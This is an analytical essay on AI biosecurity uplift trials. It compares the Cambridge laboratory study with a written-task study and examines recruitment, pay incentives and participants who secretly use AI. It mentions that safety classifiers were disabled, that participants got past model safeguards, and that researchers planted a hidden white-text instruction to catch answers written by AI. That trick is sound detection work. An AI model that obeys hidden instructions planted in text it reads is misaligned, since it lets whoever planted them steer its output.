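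It excluded complete beginners on the grounds that they could not act on a model's instructions, and more skilled people on the grounds that they could already plan an attack without help and would inflate the measured effect. The second argument is weak because random assignment would put skilled people in both arms, and their existing ability would raise the scores in both. They might well gain more or less than novices, but that would be a reason to report their results separately.

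The upper limit on qualifications also fits some safety policies poorly. Amazon's biology group excluded people who had finished a biology degree, though they match Anthropic's description of somebody with basic training. A negative result from that group therefore doesn't show whether the model would help such graduates.

The study had three groups. One planned without the model, and another planned with it. The third planned without it for six hours, then returned for a four-hour session to improve the plan with the model's help. Some of the improvement between the third group's two sessions could come from the extra time, since nobody returned for four more hours without the model. But the team declared material uplift only if the model also helped people who were starting from scratch, which guards against mistaking the effect of extra time for uplift.

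### What practitioners say about recruitment

Research teams say little in their published papers about why they settled for the participants they had. The interviews by Paskov and colleagues are the best source on this. Paskov's team approached 53 people, 16 of whom agreed to an interview in July or August 2025. The team found candidates partly by asking interviewees to suggest others (snowball sampling).

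The 16 studies that came up ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. Six were about biology, and the rest covered software, cybersecurity, medicine, the social sciences and other fields. All but one randomly assigned people to have access to AI or not. Most teams recruited participants through partner organisations, social media or direct contact with suitable people. Three of the 16 will probably never be made public because of security or commercial secrecy.

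Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so their estimate of uplift depends on how well the study's design, incentives and task description get other people to behave like attackers. When suitable participants are scarce or expensive, such as scientists in a narrow specialty, a team may recruit cheaper, less experienced people or fewer people than it wanted.

Some teams choose a narrow group to reduce the variation between participants or keep them from dropping out. In the formula above, halving the standard deviation increases a trial's sensitivity as much as recruiting four times as many people. A trial of 40 similar biology students may therefore detect an effect that a trial of 40 assorted adults would miss, but it provides less evidence about people who are not biology students.

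Paskov and colleagues warn that readers will extrapolate too confidently if a team does not state such choices clearly. The risk is greatest when a policy decision depends on rare or hostile behaviour.

The practitioners interviewed were themselves a convenience sample. Thirteen of the 16 were men, 14 worked at institutions in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, so their account may miss problems common in company trials. RAND released the study by Paskov and colleagues as a working paper in March 2026, and it may not have had formal peer review.

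### Why researchers settle for these samples

Because of ethics review, researchers tend to use consenting volunteers, and sometimes fewer of them. OpenAI limited its trial to 100 people partly because each repetition would expose a new group to information about biological threats, and other developers would be running their own trials. It also based each of its five tasks on a different process and a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a method for making one weapon. Amazon allowed more exposure in its trial, where several hundred people, vetted by the team beforehand, each worked through most stages of a single attack.

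Security requirements narrow the pool further. Researchers learn more about the worst case by testing a model without safeguards, but the developer has to trust whoever uses it. This need for trust favours employees, contractors under confidentiality agreements and people who can pass a background check. It also excludes applicants with a criminal record or the wrong citizenship, some of whom may resemble attackers more closely than the people who remain.

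A limited budget forces researchers to choose between recruiting many people and studying each for many hours. If all 153 people in the Cambridge trial had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent 23,868 hours in total. OpenAI's trial needed at most 500 hours, and Amazon's about 3,900. At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, participants' time would cost about $597,000 in Cambridge, $12,500 at OpenAI and $97,000 at Amazon. Experts would charge far more than $25 an hour.

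Scoring adds to the cost of a study. Amazon's participants wrote about 700 plans, and at least four specialists rated each one, for a total of at least 2,800 or so ratings. OpenAI also had to pay for software and security. A team with a fixed budget may get more useful evidence from students than from a handful of experts, as long as it wants to learn about students.

Teams are also short of time, because a developer may release a newer model before a long trial ends. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a company had changed a model while the team was still designing its study. A team that wants a result before a release date has good reason to use its own staff, a contractor firm's existing workforce or students at a nearby university.

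## Why did two studies of paid novices reach such different results?

In February 2026, two teams published studies of paid novices who had used largely the same AI models, the leading ones of mid-2025. In the Cambridge laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where people answered questions and wrote code, novices with AI did several times better than novices without it. The studies differed in their tasks, time limits and scoring, and each of these could produce a gap by itself. The teams may also have recruited different kinds of people. If that explains the gap, neither result can safely be applied to anyone else.

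### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the Cambridge trial, paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. Hong and colleagues don't state the amounts. Attendance averaged 37 of the 39 sessions. Twenty-five of the 153 participants, 13 in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm, left early or missed too many sessions, but the main analysis still included them. Because these losses were split almost evenly, dropout is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

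The recruits were probably better at reasoning than most people. At the end of the study, 127 of them took a non-verbal reasoning test and averaged about 115, on a scale where the general average is 100 and roughly one person in six scores above 115.

To succeed on the main outcome, a participant had to complete three of the five exercises: keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The published ratios and differences imply the following success rates.

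| Exercise | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Main outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

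The AI arm did better on four of the five exercises, but every interval includes 1, the value for no difference. Cell culture came closest to a clear result (p = 0.059). The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025).

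That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The team used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The team also did not correct for testing several exercises. Leaving out people who stopped attending weakens the protection of random assignment, because people in the two arms may have left for different reasons.

Few people finished the harder exercises, so the team fitted a statistical model to all five exercises together. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical exercise of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range to which the model assigns 95% of the probability) of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. The team added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it is still a better guide than the 0.79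 for the main outcome, which depends on nine people. That figure would have been 1.18 if two more people in the AI arm had finished.

The team also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and 21 of them were reached by more people in the AI arm than in the control arm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend that did not reach significance, which seems fair.

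Hong and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a larger effect. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, based on pilot simulations. In a companion forecasting study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were around 6% in both arms, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

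### Ten non-scientists and 47 people who could code

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by a team from Scale AI and SecureBio, divided people into two groups based on their self-reported backgrounds. Novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

Ten people came mostly from outside science and engineering, with degrees in subjects such as English, film, sociology and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months for $28 an hour. Most were staff who worked in person and got no reward for correct answers. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program in Python. They took on longer coding and planning tasks, usually one each, for $50 an hour. Some people in both groups had already worked on testing AI models or writing prompts for them.

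The team doesn't say how it recruited these people. It thanks Scale AI's red team and "the engineering volunteers" for their hours of work, which suggests it recruited people close to the company. People who answered a notice at a Boston university would have had a somewhat different background.

The team randomly assigned the 47 coders to work with or without AI. The ten non-scientists instead switched between the two conditions with each task. They picked tasks from a shared spreadsheet, giving priority to whichever test had the fewest completed answers. Alternation is weaker than random assignment because someone who knows which condition comes next could choose a task to suit it, though there is no sign that anyone did.

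Most of the questions had a limit of 90 minutes. The table gives four of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Who took it | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | Non-scientists | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-scientists | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| A coding task on gene fragments | Coders | 0.167 | 0.778 |
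| Long-Form Virology (up to 13 hours) | Coders | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Across all eight sets of tasks, the team reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

Most of the evidence for this figure probably comes from very few people. If the study went as planned, the ten non-scientists gave almost 400 answers and the coders about 60. Hundreds of answers can narrow an interval considerably, but they are better evidence about those ten people than about novices in general. The weakness of the coding results is instead the small number of answers, with only about 15 people per task. The scores on the gene-fragment task match 7 of 9 people passing with AI and 1 of 6 without it.

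### The two ratios are on different scales

The pooled laboratory estimate of 1.42 and the written-task estimate of 4.16 look nearly three times apart. But 1.42 is a risk ratio and 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

An accuracy of 5%, about what the novices without AI achieved, means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18%, close to the "over 17%" in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The risk ratio is therefore:

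18% ÷ 5% = 3.6

The same conversion turns the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 into about 2.4 to 5.3. This overlaps slightly with the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so chance may account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The baselines matter too, because a high success rate in the control arm limits how large the risk ratio can be. In cell culture, 55% of the control arm succeeded, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded. For pipetting, the limit was 1.3. The cell-culture gain was 13.6 percentage points, about the same as the overall gain on the written tasks (from 5% to 17 or 18%), so these two results disagree only when they are compared as ratios.

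This doesn't explain the whole difference. The three harder laboratory exercises had low success rates without AI, which left room for a large risk ratio. In molecular cloning, a risk ratio of 3.6 would have meant that about 66% of the AI arm succeeded, but only 16% did.

The teams also counted different things as success. A person who completed most of the core laboratory sequence scored nothing on the main outcome, whereas participants in the written study could score on each question. When Hong and colleagues scored progress through each exercise instead of completion, they put the probability that AI had helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the exercise. These results are in the same direction as the written study's, although the effects are still modest.

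### What the model could do without the person

A model can produce the whole answer to a written question, and a novice who copies it will score as well as the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, about 80% of the participants with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions, and the team concluded that these participants' responses often contained text written by the model.

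The novices would often have scored higher if they had copied more of the models' answers. On a test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 28% for the novices. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, so the comparison exaggerates how much of their models' ability the novices failed to use.

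There were exceptions. Novices with AI matched the average model on the pathogen test, and they beat even the best model, by 0.278 to 0.211, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of general knowledge. But a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, so that result is hard to trust.

The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. But the comparison favored the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of those tests.

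If a model alone scores far above an unaided novice, a study will find large uplift with almost any recruits who are willing to use the model and at least sometimes trust it. Their backgrounds will affect how close they come to the model's score, but most of the gain comes from the model.

None of the chatbots in the Cambridge trial could complete an exercise alone in this way, because somebody had to handle the cells. Even so, the effect of AI seems to have depended less on whether a task was physical than on whether the model could give a correct answer that the control arm could not easily find elsewhere. The AI arm made its clearest gain in cell culture, which is largely handwork, and did slightly worse than the control arm in cloning, where part of the difficulty was choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents from a list. Among the written tasks, Long-Form Virology showed no gain.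 The team suspects this was because it gave everyone the key scientific paper, so the control group didn't have to search for it.

### Wrong answers and what they cost

Hong and colleagues reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that for cloning the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants in the AI arm first requested materials sooner than those in the control arm, but took about as long to request the correct ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

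A separate team, from SecureBio and RAND, has since reanalysed the transcripts. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends both the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. They also show that the accuracy of advice rose between the two models.

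If the advice was wrong, a more diligent novice who followed it would also have failed, which weakens the case for blaming the recruits. Trained biologists might have asked better questions or spotted the errors, but the participants in the written study were novices too. The errors can explain the gap between the studies only if they hurt performance more in the laboratory.

They probably did. On a multiple-choice test, a mistake costs one question and the next one starts afresh. In the cloning exercise, success required two products that both matched their targets, and one wrong fragment could waste days of work. A model that is right 70% of the time on each of five necessary and independent choices gets all five right only about 17% of the time:

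0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The 70% figure is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any long procedure. Participants can have a good average score on separate questions and still have a poor chance of finishing the whole procedure.

Refusals cannot explain the gap. The Cambridge study used models with their safety classifiers switched off, while participants in the written study used models with safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that nearly 90% of those participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Any refusals would have reduced the uplift in the written study, which still found the larger effect.

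### More time for the control arm to catch up

Cambridge participants had up to 156 hours, at least twelve times as long as anyone spent on a written task. Extra time can shrink uplift if people without AI eventually find what they need. That seems to have happened in cell culture, where half of the AI arm had succeeded by about day 31 and half of the control arm by about day 45. A trial that stopped after a month might well have found a larger ratio.

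In the written study, the scores of people without AI hardly rose as they worked, so another hour would not have closed the gap. Several weeks might have, since a person can learn a fair amount of virology in that time, but nobody has tested this.

But the time limit may also have reduced the measured uplift. Most people in both Cambridge arms ran out of time before finishing the harder exercises. If the AI arm was further along when the trial ended, as the intermediate stages suggest, a longer trial might have found more uplift on the main outcome. The net effect of the time limit is unknown without a longer trial.

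### Were the recruits different enough to matter?

Half of the Cambridge participants were from biological fields, while the people who answered most of the written questions had studied little or no science. People who know less biology might gain more from an assistant because they have more to learn from it.

Hong and colleagues tested this within their own sample, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder exercises. They found no significant evidence that the effect of AI varied with prior biology experience (p = 0.27), previous use of AI models (p = 0.12) or non-verbal reasoning (p = 0.90). People who reasoned better were more likely to succeed, but AI helped them about as much as the others.

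These tests could not have picked up anything subtle. On the central estimate, each standard deviation of extra biology experience multiplied the odds ratio for AI by 0.68, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36. The typical participant was about one standard deviation above having no experience at all. The overall odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8, so a complete beginner's would be roughly:

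1.8 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 2.6

The two ends of the interval give 5.3 and 1.3, so complete beginners may have gained a lot more than the average participant, or somewhat less.

Skill with AI looks like a more promising explanation, but the Cambridge trial, the only one that could have supported it, did not. The Cambridge participants had a four-hour introduction, and some barely used the models afterwards, while Scale AI's participants included people who had tested models or written prompts before. Within the Cambridge trial, however, people who reported more experience with AI models seemed to gain less from them, if anything, and those who used the models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. These results don't refute the explanation, because self-reported experience is a crude measure of skill and heavy use may be a sign that somebody is stuck.

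The written study offers a more useful comparison, because its coders all came from the same pool. With AI, they scored 4.7 times as high on the gene-fragment task but no higher on Long-Form Virology. On another coding task, both groups scored zero. The non-scientists, who had very different backgrounds, scored 5.4 times as high with AI on the Virology Capabilities Test. So the effect varied widely between tasks within one pool of recruits, but was similar across two different pools when the tasks suited the models. The groups were tiny, and a few unusual people could have distorted any of these ratios. Even so, this is about the best evidence available, and it suggests that the tasks mattered more than the people.

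The choice of participants probably explains only a small part of the gap. Differences in the tasks, baselines, scoring and consequences of errors can account for most of it, without assuming that the Cambridge participants and Scale AI's recruits would respond to an assistant differently. Because the studies differed in all these respects at once, the exact share due to the choice of participants can't be determined. Giving the Cambridge participants the written tests, or the Scale AI participants the laboratory exercises, would have helped to separate these effects.

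The choice of participants can still matter a lot. On the molecular biology test, novices would have nearly doubled their scores by submitting the models' answers unchanged. Recruits more willing to rely on the models would have shown more uplift on written tasks, which would have widened the gap between the studies.

Comparing the two studies also doesn't test whether paid novices resemble attackers, because both teams paid by the hour and neither recruited people who intended harm. These shared features can't explain why the results differ, but they could bias both. Apart from the rates, the main difference in pay was the Cambridge completion bonus, which people in both arms could earn.

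### Still waiting for a laboratory trial with newer models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues concerns advice, and gives no success rates for people who followed the newer models' advice in a laboratory. The best evidence on physical work therefore comes from studies of models that were more than a year old by then.

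Part of the reason is the work involved. METR (2026) reports that a trial on this scale took a team of four more than a year. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it employs one of the Cambridge trial's senior authors. It says the main barrier, ahead of cost, is a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations. METR thinks later trials could be faster because researchers now know more about how to run them.

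The result of a repeat could change how worried people are. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Models in 2026 give more accurate advice, so a repeat could plausibly find a larger effect, particularly in cloning, where bad advice hurt results so much. It is hard to guess how much larger, because novices with correct instructions would still have to carry them out. In cell culture, 31% of the AI arm failed even though the mid-2025 models already gave usable instructions.

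## How does payment change what participants do?

The Cambridge laboratory trial and the written study both paid novices by the hour. Hourly pay gets people to attend, but they decide how hard to work, and an AI assistant can make hard work either less necessary or more useful. Payment also affects whether participants follow the rules, particularly the ban on AI use in the control arm.

### What each scheme pays for

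Research teams pay participants in four main ways, often in combination.

| Scheme | What it rewards | What it leaves unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Turning up and handing something in | Care, time spent and success |
| Hourly wage | Attendance | Success, and working quickly |
| Completion bonus | Reaching the end | Partial progress, and quality above the pass mark |
| Prize for performance | Scoring higher than others | Effort by people who see no chance of winning |

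Under a flat fee, participants who rush earn more per hour than those who take care. Training exercises like those in the study of freelance developers can screen out the most careless participants. An hourly wage removes this reason to rush, but someone can still attend every session and give up on a difficult task.

A completion bonus gives participants a reason to work hard, but a weak one when success is unlikely. Suppose the bonus is $500, and hard work would raise a control participant's chance of finishing from 1% to 2%. The extra work is worth $5 on average. If the same work would raise the chance of a participant with AI from 3% to 6%, it is worth $15, so the same bonus gives the AI arm a stronger incentive to try. This is only partly a flaw, because an assistant that makes success more likely might encourage a real attacker too. But the size of this effect in the trial depends on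 the bonus the researchers happened to choose.

Prizes can inflate the measured uplift if both arms compete for the same ones. Control participants know they don't have the assistant, and some may stop trying if they expect to lose. Their lower scores would increase the measured uplift even though the model hadn't helped the other arm any more. Separate prizes for each arm would avoid this. A team can also pay for each correct answer, which gives weaker participants a reason to continue even if they could never win a prize.

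### Experiments on pay and effort

Economists running experiments usually pay people according to how well they do, because they assume people won't try very hard otherwise. Psychologists tend to assume that people try anyway. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied the reward for good performance, and found that the most common result was no effect on average performance. Higher pay often reduced the spread of results, probably because fewer people gave careless answers.

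Camerer and Hogarth's review mostly covers studies they already knew of, and they counted results without pooling them statistically, so some of the null results may only reflect small samples. Still, going from no reward for performance to a small one made a difference more often than going from a small reward to a large one, which is useful to know when designing an uplift study.

In one of the reviewed experiments, people studied a list of 28 accounting controls. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they got right, plus a $5 bonus for the top five. Those paid by performance worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. The extra effort hardly helped when participants only had to recognise the items on a new list, where the scores were 16.3 and 15.8.

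A small reward can also backfire. In *Pay Enough* (1998; published in a journal in 2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions like those in university entrance tests. Every student received 60 shekels (about $17) for taking part, and students in three of the four groups of 40 also earned money for each correct answer.

| Pay per correct answer | Average correct answers | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
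|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

The tiny payment seems to have lowered the average score from 28.4, with no payment per answer, to 23.1. But the evidence for this drop is fairly weak (p = 0.0875), and much of it comes from students who barely tried. Eight students in the 0.1-shekel group answered nothing correctly, compared with four in the group that earned nothing per answer. Among those with at least 16 correct answers, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that students decided whether to make an effort at all, and that the offer of a trivial sum led some of them not to.

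"Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" reports a similar pattern among pairs of high-school students collecting door to door for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who could keep 1% of the total collected 154, and those who could keep 10% collected 219.

A much larger experiment did not find that very small payments reduce effort. For *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) recruited about 9,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone received $1 to press two keys alternately, as fast as possible, for ten minutes. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points raised performance by 33% compared with no bonus, and raising the bonus to 10 cents added only another 7%. Even a bonus of a tenth of a cent, worth perhaps 2 cents over the whole session, raised performance by 24% compared with no bonus. The academic experts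 who forecast the results had, on average, expected a bonus that small to reduce effort.

DellaVigna and Pope also tried to motivate people without paying them more, by comparing them with others or telling them that the task mattered. These messages raised performance by 15 to 21%. Telling participants in an uplift study why the work is important might therefore be a cheap way to increase their effort, although key-pressing is very different from planning or laboratory work.

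DellaVigna and Pope later repeated their experiment and changed parts of it. In *Stability of Experimental Results* (2022), they report near-perfect replication and full stability across demographic groups. The results differed considerably when they changed the task, mostly because the new task added noise. The replication is reassuring about the original finding, but the differences between tasks make it risky to apply a figure such as 33% to another kind of work.

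### Tasks that respond to pay and tasks limited by skill

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by treating performance as a product of effort and know-how. More pay can increase effort, but it can't add much know-how in an experiment lasting an hour or two. Pay therefore helps most with work that almost anyone can do better by concentrating, such as memorising, copying data or assembling things. It makes little difference when a task is so easy that everyone does well, or so hard that trying harder doesn't help.

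They also describe a review of 47 studies. Most of the 41 that measured how much people produced found that higher pay increased output. Only six measured quality, and they found weak effects.

Scores in Haifa varied widely even among students with the same incentive. Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the data in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings* and concluded that ability mattered much more than pay. The median student in the 1-shekel group gave 13 more correct answers than the median student in the 0.1-shekel group, whereas the best and worst students with the same high pay were 34 answers apart. But comparing a gap between medians with a gap between extremes favours their conclusion. The middle half of scores in the 1-shekel group spanned 13 answers, the same as the gap between the two groups' medians. It is safer to conclude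 that ability mattered at least as much as pay, and even that depends on their assumption that students with the same incentive tried about equally hard.

Many uplift studies mix work that improves with effort and work that depends more on knowledge. Extra effort probably helps with searching through papers, keeping notes and repeating a failed procedure. Recognising that a chatbot has recommended the wrong DNA fragment depends more on knowledge, and a novice who is paid twice as much will not necessarily notice the error. In the Cambridge trial, diligence probably helped more with cell culture than with cloning, but the trial did not vary pay and so could not test this.

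The length of a study also matters. Camerer and Hogarth warn that short experiments may understate the effect of incentives, because people with more time can take advice, practise and acquire the skill they lacked. Over eight weeks, a generous bonus might lead somebody to study molecular biology in the evenings, which a 90-minute test leaves no time to do.

Paying people for performance can even make them perform worse. In another experiment in the review, participants predicted which students had won honours, using a formula they knew was right 70% of the time. Those paid for correct predictions abandoned the formula more often and did slightly worse. The same could happen with an AI assistant. On some tests in the written study, novices would have done better to submit the model's answers unchanged. A bonus might have led them to second-guess the model even more, in which case more motivated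 participants would have shown less uplift.

### Weak effort can push the result either way

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. When a developer compares a model's score with people's scores, the standard asks it to report how it motivated those people, how long they typically spent on a question, and any signs that they lacked motivation or ignored instructions. The example they wrote to illustrate good reporting has $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and a survey in which 14 of 15 participants rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. (Self-ratings are weak evidence, since people who have just earned $200 an hour may not want to admit to slacking.)

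An uplift study has people in both arms, so the effect of low effort depends on whether it lowers scores more in one arm than in the other. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if people do not try, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is, which is right when a model's scores are compared with people's.

Suppose that at full effort, 2% of people succeed without AI and 6% with it. The invented figures below show three things that could happen if participants don't try very hard. The last column gives roughly how many people each arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

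| Situation | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Difference | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 2% | 6% | 3 | 4 points | 370 |
| Low effort halves both rates | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 770 |
| AI replaces the missing effort | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points | 280 |
| AI's errors need effort to catch | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 points | 7,700 |

The numbers of people come from a standard approximation:

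people per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without AI and q is the rate with AI, both as fractions. The approximation is rough when successes are this rare, but it is good enough to compare the rows.

If low effort halves both rates, from 6% and 2% to 3% and 1%, the ratio stays at 3, but the difference falls to 2 percentage points and the trial needs about twice as many people. This could happen if half the participants in each arm made no attempt, as some of the Haifa students seem to have done. A team that did not enlarge its trial would be more likely to find no significant difference.

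If the assistant does work that unmotivated participants would otherwise skip, low effort reduces the success rate proportionally more in the control arm. For example, the rate could fall from 2% to 1% without AI and from 6% to 5% with it. The ratio between the arms would then rise from 3 to 5, while the difference would stay at 4 percentage points.

If the assistant makes mistakes that a diligent person would catch, low effort reduces success more in the AI arm than in the control arm. The AI arm's success rate drops from 6% to 1.5%, which is only 1.5 times the control arm's rate, and a trial would need thousands of people to detect the remaining difference.

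Weak motivation can therefore bias results in either direction, and the task gives some indication of which. On written questions that a model can answer well on its own, AI seems to replace effort, because a bored participant can paste in the question and submit the reply. Cloning with mid-2025 models seems more like a task where effort helps participants catch errors, at least if they know enough to catch them. If so, poor motivation would have raised the ratio in the written study and lowered it in the laboratory, widening the gap between them. Neither study varied pay, so this is a guess.

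Researchers could test the effect of payment by randomly assigning pay as well as AI access. A trial with four groups (AI or no AI, wage alone or wage plus bonus) would show whether uplift changes when people have more reason to succeed. It would need many more participants, because a change in uplift is harder to detect than uplift.

Even such a trial could only cover the range of effort that payment can produce. Attackers have their own motives, and may work harder than any paid participant or give up sooner.

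### When the control arm uses AI in secret

A bonus for success also gives participants more reason to cheat, mainly in the control arm. Control participants could improve their chances by opening a chatbot on their own phones, while people in the AI arm already have an assistant and so have less to gain from using another one.

How tempting it is for control participants to use AI secretly depends on what they stand to lose. Suppose a trial as long as the Cambridge one, with 156 hours of work, paid $25 an hour and a $500 completion bonus. If secretly using AI raised a control participant's chance of success from 2% to 6%, it would add $20 to their expected bonus. Anyone caught would lose $3,900 in wages, so cheating would raise expected earnings only if the chance of being caught were below about 0.5%.

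A single four-hour written session might pay $100, plus a $50 bonus for passing, and nothing to anyone caught cheating. If AI raises the chance of passing from 10% to 60%, cheating with it raises expected pay whenever the chance of being caught is below about 19%. Short written studies with bonuses therefore need closer supervision than long laboratory trials, at least if participants care only about money.

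Participants can still be tempted to use a chatbot when there is no bonus. With a flat fee, a chatbot lets them finish sooner and move on to other paid work. With an hourly wage, it saves them effort. Some people will also want to do well whatever they are paid.

Secret use makes the control arm resemble the AI arm. If a share c of the control participants use AI and do as well as the AI arm, then:

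measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If the true success rates were 2% without AI and 6% with it, secret AI use by 24% of the control arm would raise that arm's success rate to about 3%. The difference between the arms would fall from 4 percentage points to 3, and the risk ratio from 3 to 2. Unlike weak effort, secret AI use biases the result in a predictable direction, toward finding no effect. If AI helps, the trial will therefore make the model look safer than it is.

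*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of paid online workers used a language model even though the researchers had explicitly asked them not to. People working unsupervised at home are a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory, where staff can watch participants, take away their phones (as OpenAI did with its experts) and block AI tools on the network. But participants in a trial lasting several weeks go home after every session, and the laboratory's network block doesn't cover their phones there.

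Participants can also contaminate the control arm without anyone in it using a chatbot. If someone in the AI arm tells a control participant what the model recommended, the control participant gets part of the benefit. Under a completion bonus, helping a friend in the other arm doesn't reduce a participant's pay, whereas a prize for the top few gives people a reason to keep useful advice to themselves. A prize might therefore reduce sharing but make it more tempting to cheat alone.

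### When participants hand the whole task to AI

Some online participants have an AI model complete nearly all of their tasks. In a pilot study that Rilla and colleagues ran through the recruitment platform Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting does not prove AI use, but some answers were obviously machine-written, including abstract summaries of all the previous instructions. Participants can also use AI agents that operate a web browser, read the instructions and fill in an entire questionnaire with little or no human help.

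When participants in an uplift study hand their tasks to an AI, the effect on the result depends on which arm they are in. If control participants do it, the formula above applies. If 45% of them did, a true difference of 4 points would shrink to 2.2, and a risk ratio of 3 to about 1.6. If everyone in both arms did, the study would compare one set of AI answers with another and find almost no uplift, however much the assistant helped people who would otherwise have worked alone.

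Participants in the AI arm are supposed to use the assistant, and some may hand it a whole written task, as an attacker might. The result is then close to a test of the model alone. It is a more serious problem if participants use their own chatbot instead of the one the researchers provide. A participant who subscribes to a newer model might use it for the hard parts, and the researchers would attribute its help to the older model they are testing. This could overstate or understate how much the tested model helps, because the substitute might also be a worse model or refuse more often.

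Rilla and colleagues point out that AI-written answers tend to resemble one another more than people's answers do. If many participants submit AI-written answers, the scores may vary less, making the estimate look more precise than it should. A narrow confidence interval therefore doesn't show that participants followed the rules.

Detecting the problem afterwards is difficult. In their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and recorded that 4.7% of participants tried it. They also hid an instruction in white text that people could not see but software could read, and 16 participants (1.6%) included the word it asked for. An automated bot check had given suspicious scores to only two of those 16. A few people who passed all the checks still gave identical nonsensical answers.

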